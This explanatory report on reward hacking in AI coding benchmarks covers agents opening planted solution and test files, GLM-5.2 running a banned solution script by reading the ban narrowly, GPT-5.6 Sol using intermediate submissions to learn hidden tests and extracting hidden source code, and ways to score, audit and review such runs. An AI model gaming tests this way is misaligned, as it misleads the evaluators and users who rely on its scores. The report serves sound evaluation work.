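For four of the models, a general warning cut the rate of file access roughly in half, and a ban on solution and test files brought it close to zero. Gemini accessed the files more often with the general warning than without one, and its rate was still 16.3% under a direct ban on the folder. Under the same ban, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script in one task; its reasoning was that the rule prohibited only reading the script.

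The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew where the leak was would normally remove it. In runs with that warning, agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents probably found the folder while looking around rather than searching for it as a last resort.

The developers describe their rates as lower bounds because the monitor covers only the planted files. It misses, for example, an agent that passes by exploiting a weak test. However, the monitor's record of access doesn't show why the agent opened a file or whether it used the contents. The notice in the folder describes the files but doesn't prohibit reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

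The rates are therefore a lower bound on all shortcuts, though some of the counted runs may not have been deliberate cheating. They also don't measure how many passes on ordinary Terminal-Bench are false, because ordinary tasks don't leave the answer in an open folder.

One kind of cheating also does not predict another. The developers ran four of the same models on two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks that no honest solution could pass. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. An evaluator who reports a cheating rate should say which behaviour it covers.

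### How to score a run that cheated

After finding a cheating run, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts. It passes four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. If the cheating runs count as failures, the agent's score is 40%. If the evaluator discards them, the score is four out of seven, or 57%. If they count as successes, the score is 70%.

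This choice made a very large difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

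| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed these tasks if it had worked honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs represent the full set well enough |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have passed all of these tasks honestly |

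METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This gives the agent no reward for breaking the rules, but it can underestimate the model's ability because, as Cursor's rescoring suggested, an agent may look up an answer it could have worked out.

Discarding the runs can bias the score because agents don't cheat at random. If they cheat mostly on the hardest tasks, the remaining set is easier. METR lost all its data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative about the model's limit. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

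Counting these runs as successes treats access to the answer as proof of skill. It also produces an estimate that the tasks can't support. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite's longest tasks take a person about a day. If a model passes more than half of even those, the task length at which it would start failing is longer than any in the suite.

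METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The result depended heavily on which runs it identified as cheating and how it scored them, and the cheating rate may depend on the wording of the instructions. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

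The best rule for scoring runs that cheated depends on how people will use the score. A leaderboard should count cheating as failure, since otherwise it rewards developers whose agents cheat. For a safety decision, that score could be too low, so the evaluator should also publish the scores under the other rules and rerun the affected tasks after closing the leak.

### What to publish with a score

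Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should include an *audit trail* that states how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the evaluator did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the evaluator should also publish a separate score for those.

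He wants the same from companies that report scores on their own private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, gave a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark without describing its tasks or how anyone had checked them. Under his proposal, OpenAI would also have presented its audits of the two SWE-bench versions differently. It published the overall findings but not the verdict on each task, so other evaluators couldn't leave out the broken ones.

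An audit trail for a coding agent should also cover the runs. Combining Ganhotra's list with the practices of CAISI and METR, a score report would state:

- the versions of the benchmark, the harness and the agent, with the model's effort setting and the number of attempts per task
- whether the agent could reach the network, the repository history and any tests, and what rules it received
- where the grader ran
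- how many tasks an audit found faulty, with a list of them if the tasks are public
- what share of the transcripts somebody reviewed, who or what reviewed them, and how often the reviewers were wrong on a human-checked sample
- how the evaluator scored cheating runs, and what the score would be under another rule
- who paid for the evaluation or could block its publication

METR follows the last point in its own post, where it says that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR adds that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

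Suppose an agent passes 350 of 500 tasks, and a review finds that it copied the answer in 20 of those passes. An audit has also found 50 faulty tasks, which account for 20 of the 350 passes and 2 of the 20 copied ones. The report could then give three scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As graded | 350 of 500 | 70.0% |
| With copied answers counted as failures | 330 of 500 | 66.0% |
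| The same, on sound tasks only | 312 of 450 | 69.3% |

The first and last scores are nearly equal only because the two faults happen to cancel out, which a reader who saw only the 70% couldn't know.

Transcripts let outsiders check such figures. For instance, after the leak of later commits in SWE-bench was discovered, people used the published logs to work out how much it had affected the leaderboard. For private tasks, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset.

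### Why Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro

Sometimes explaining a score is not enough, and an evaluator may drop the benchmark. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. It made the change because some models had copied fixes from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Datacurve, which built DeepSWE, had described the same problem in May, as VentureBeat reported. Datacurve stood to gain from the change, but Poolside and Cursor also found the leak.

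The change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76 on the index, moving it past Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro. The 11-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because DeepSWE also has different tasks. Cursor's method of rerunning the same tasks without the leaks measures that effect better.

Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times since, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the changes in each version. The company also publishes a reward-hacking rate, the share of all attempts that passed but then received a zero for cheating. It reports the rate only after every passing attempt has been reviewed, and warns readers not to compare rates across benchmarks because each benchmark has its own checks.

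Readers can use version numbers to see which scores are comparable. Terminal-Bench changes the first part of its version number when an update to the tasks or the agent's environment requires developers to rerun their models. Version 4.1 repaired only the graders from 4.0, so Artificial Analysis could regrade the saved outputs without new runs. This is a good reason to keep each submission along with its score.

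### Automatic disqualification or human review

Artificial Analysis disqualifies runs automatically, using rules that depend on the evidence. On FrontierCode, a private set of coding tasks, a scanner gives a zero if the agent used the reference solution, opened the original pull request or downloaded the corrected code. Less certain evidence, such as a download from a copy of the repository, goes to a judge model. On Terminal-Bench, a judge reads every passing run. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task keeps its pass.

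A judge's mistakes matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones, and an evaluator applies it to 1,000 passing runs:

| Share of passes that cheated | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 30 | 77% |
| 60% | 540 | 12 | 2% |

In the first row, scoring every flagged run as zero would wrongly fail three honest runs for every cheating one, and a person could review all 39 flags in a few days. In the second, few of the zeros would be wrong, and checking 552 transcripts by hand would take weeks. CAISI similarly advises finding and removing violations by hand if they are rare, and having the scoring system fail them automatically if they are common.

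Human reviewers don't always agree either. Luo and colleagues' two researchers disagreed on 8 of 39 runs. Evaluators can reduce such disputes by settling the rules before they see the results, and by leaving unclear cases to reviewers who don't know which model produced the run.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard rules require a transcript for every passing run. A judge model reviews the transcripts, and any run it flags for reward hacking scores zero, but the developer who submitted the agent can challenge the finding. The team also planned to publish the judge so that developers could check their runs before submitting them.

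Cheating by a developer carries a heavier penalty. If the developer has altered the benchmark or given the agent information about particular tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission, and its staff decide whether the developer may return. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had uploaded the test folders with its agent but said this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench invited it to resubmit. An automatic check could have found the test folders, but a person had to decide whether to believe the explanation.
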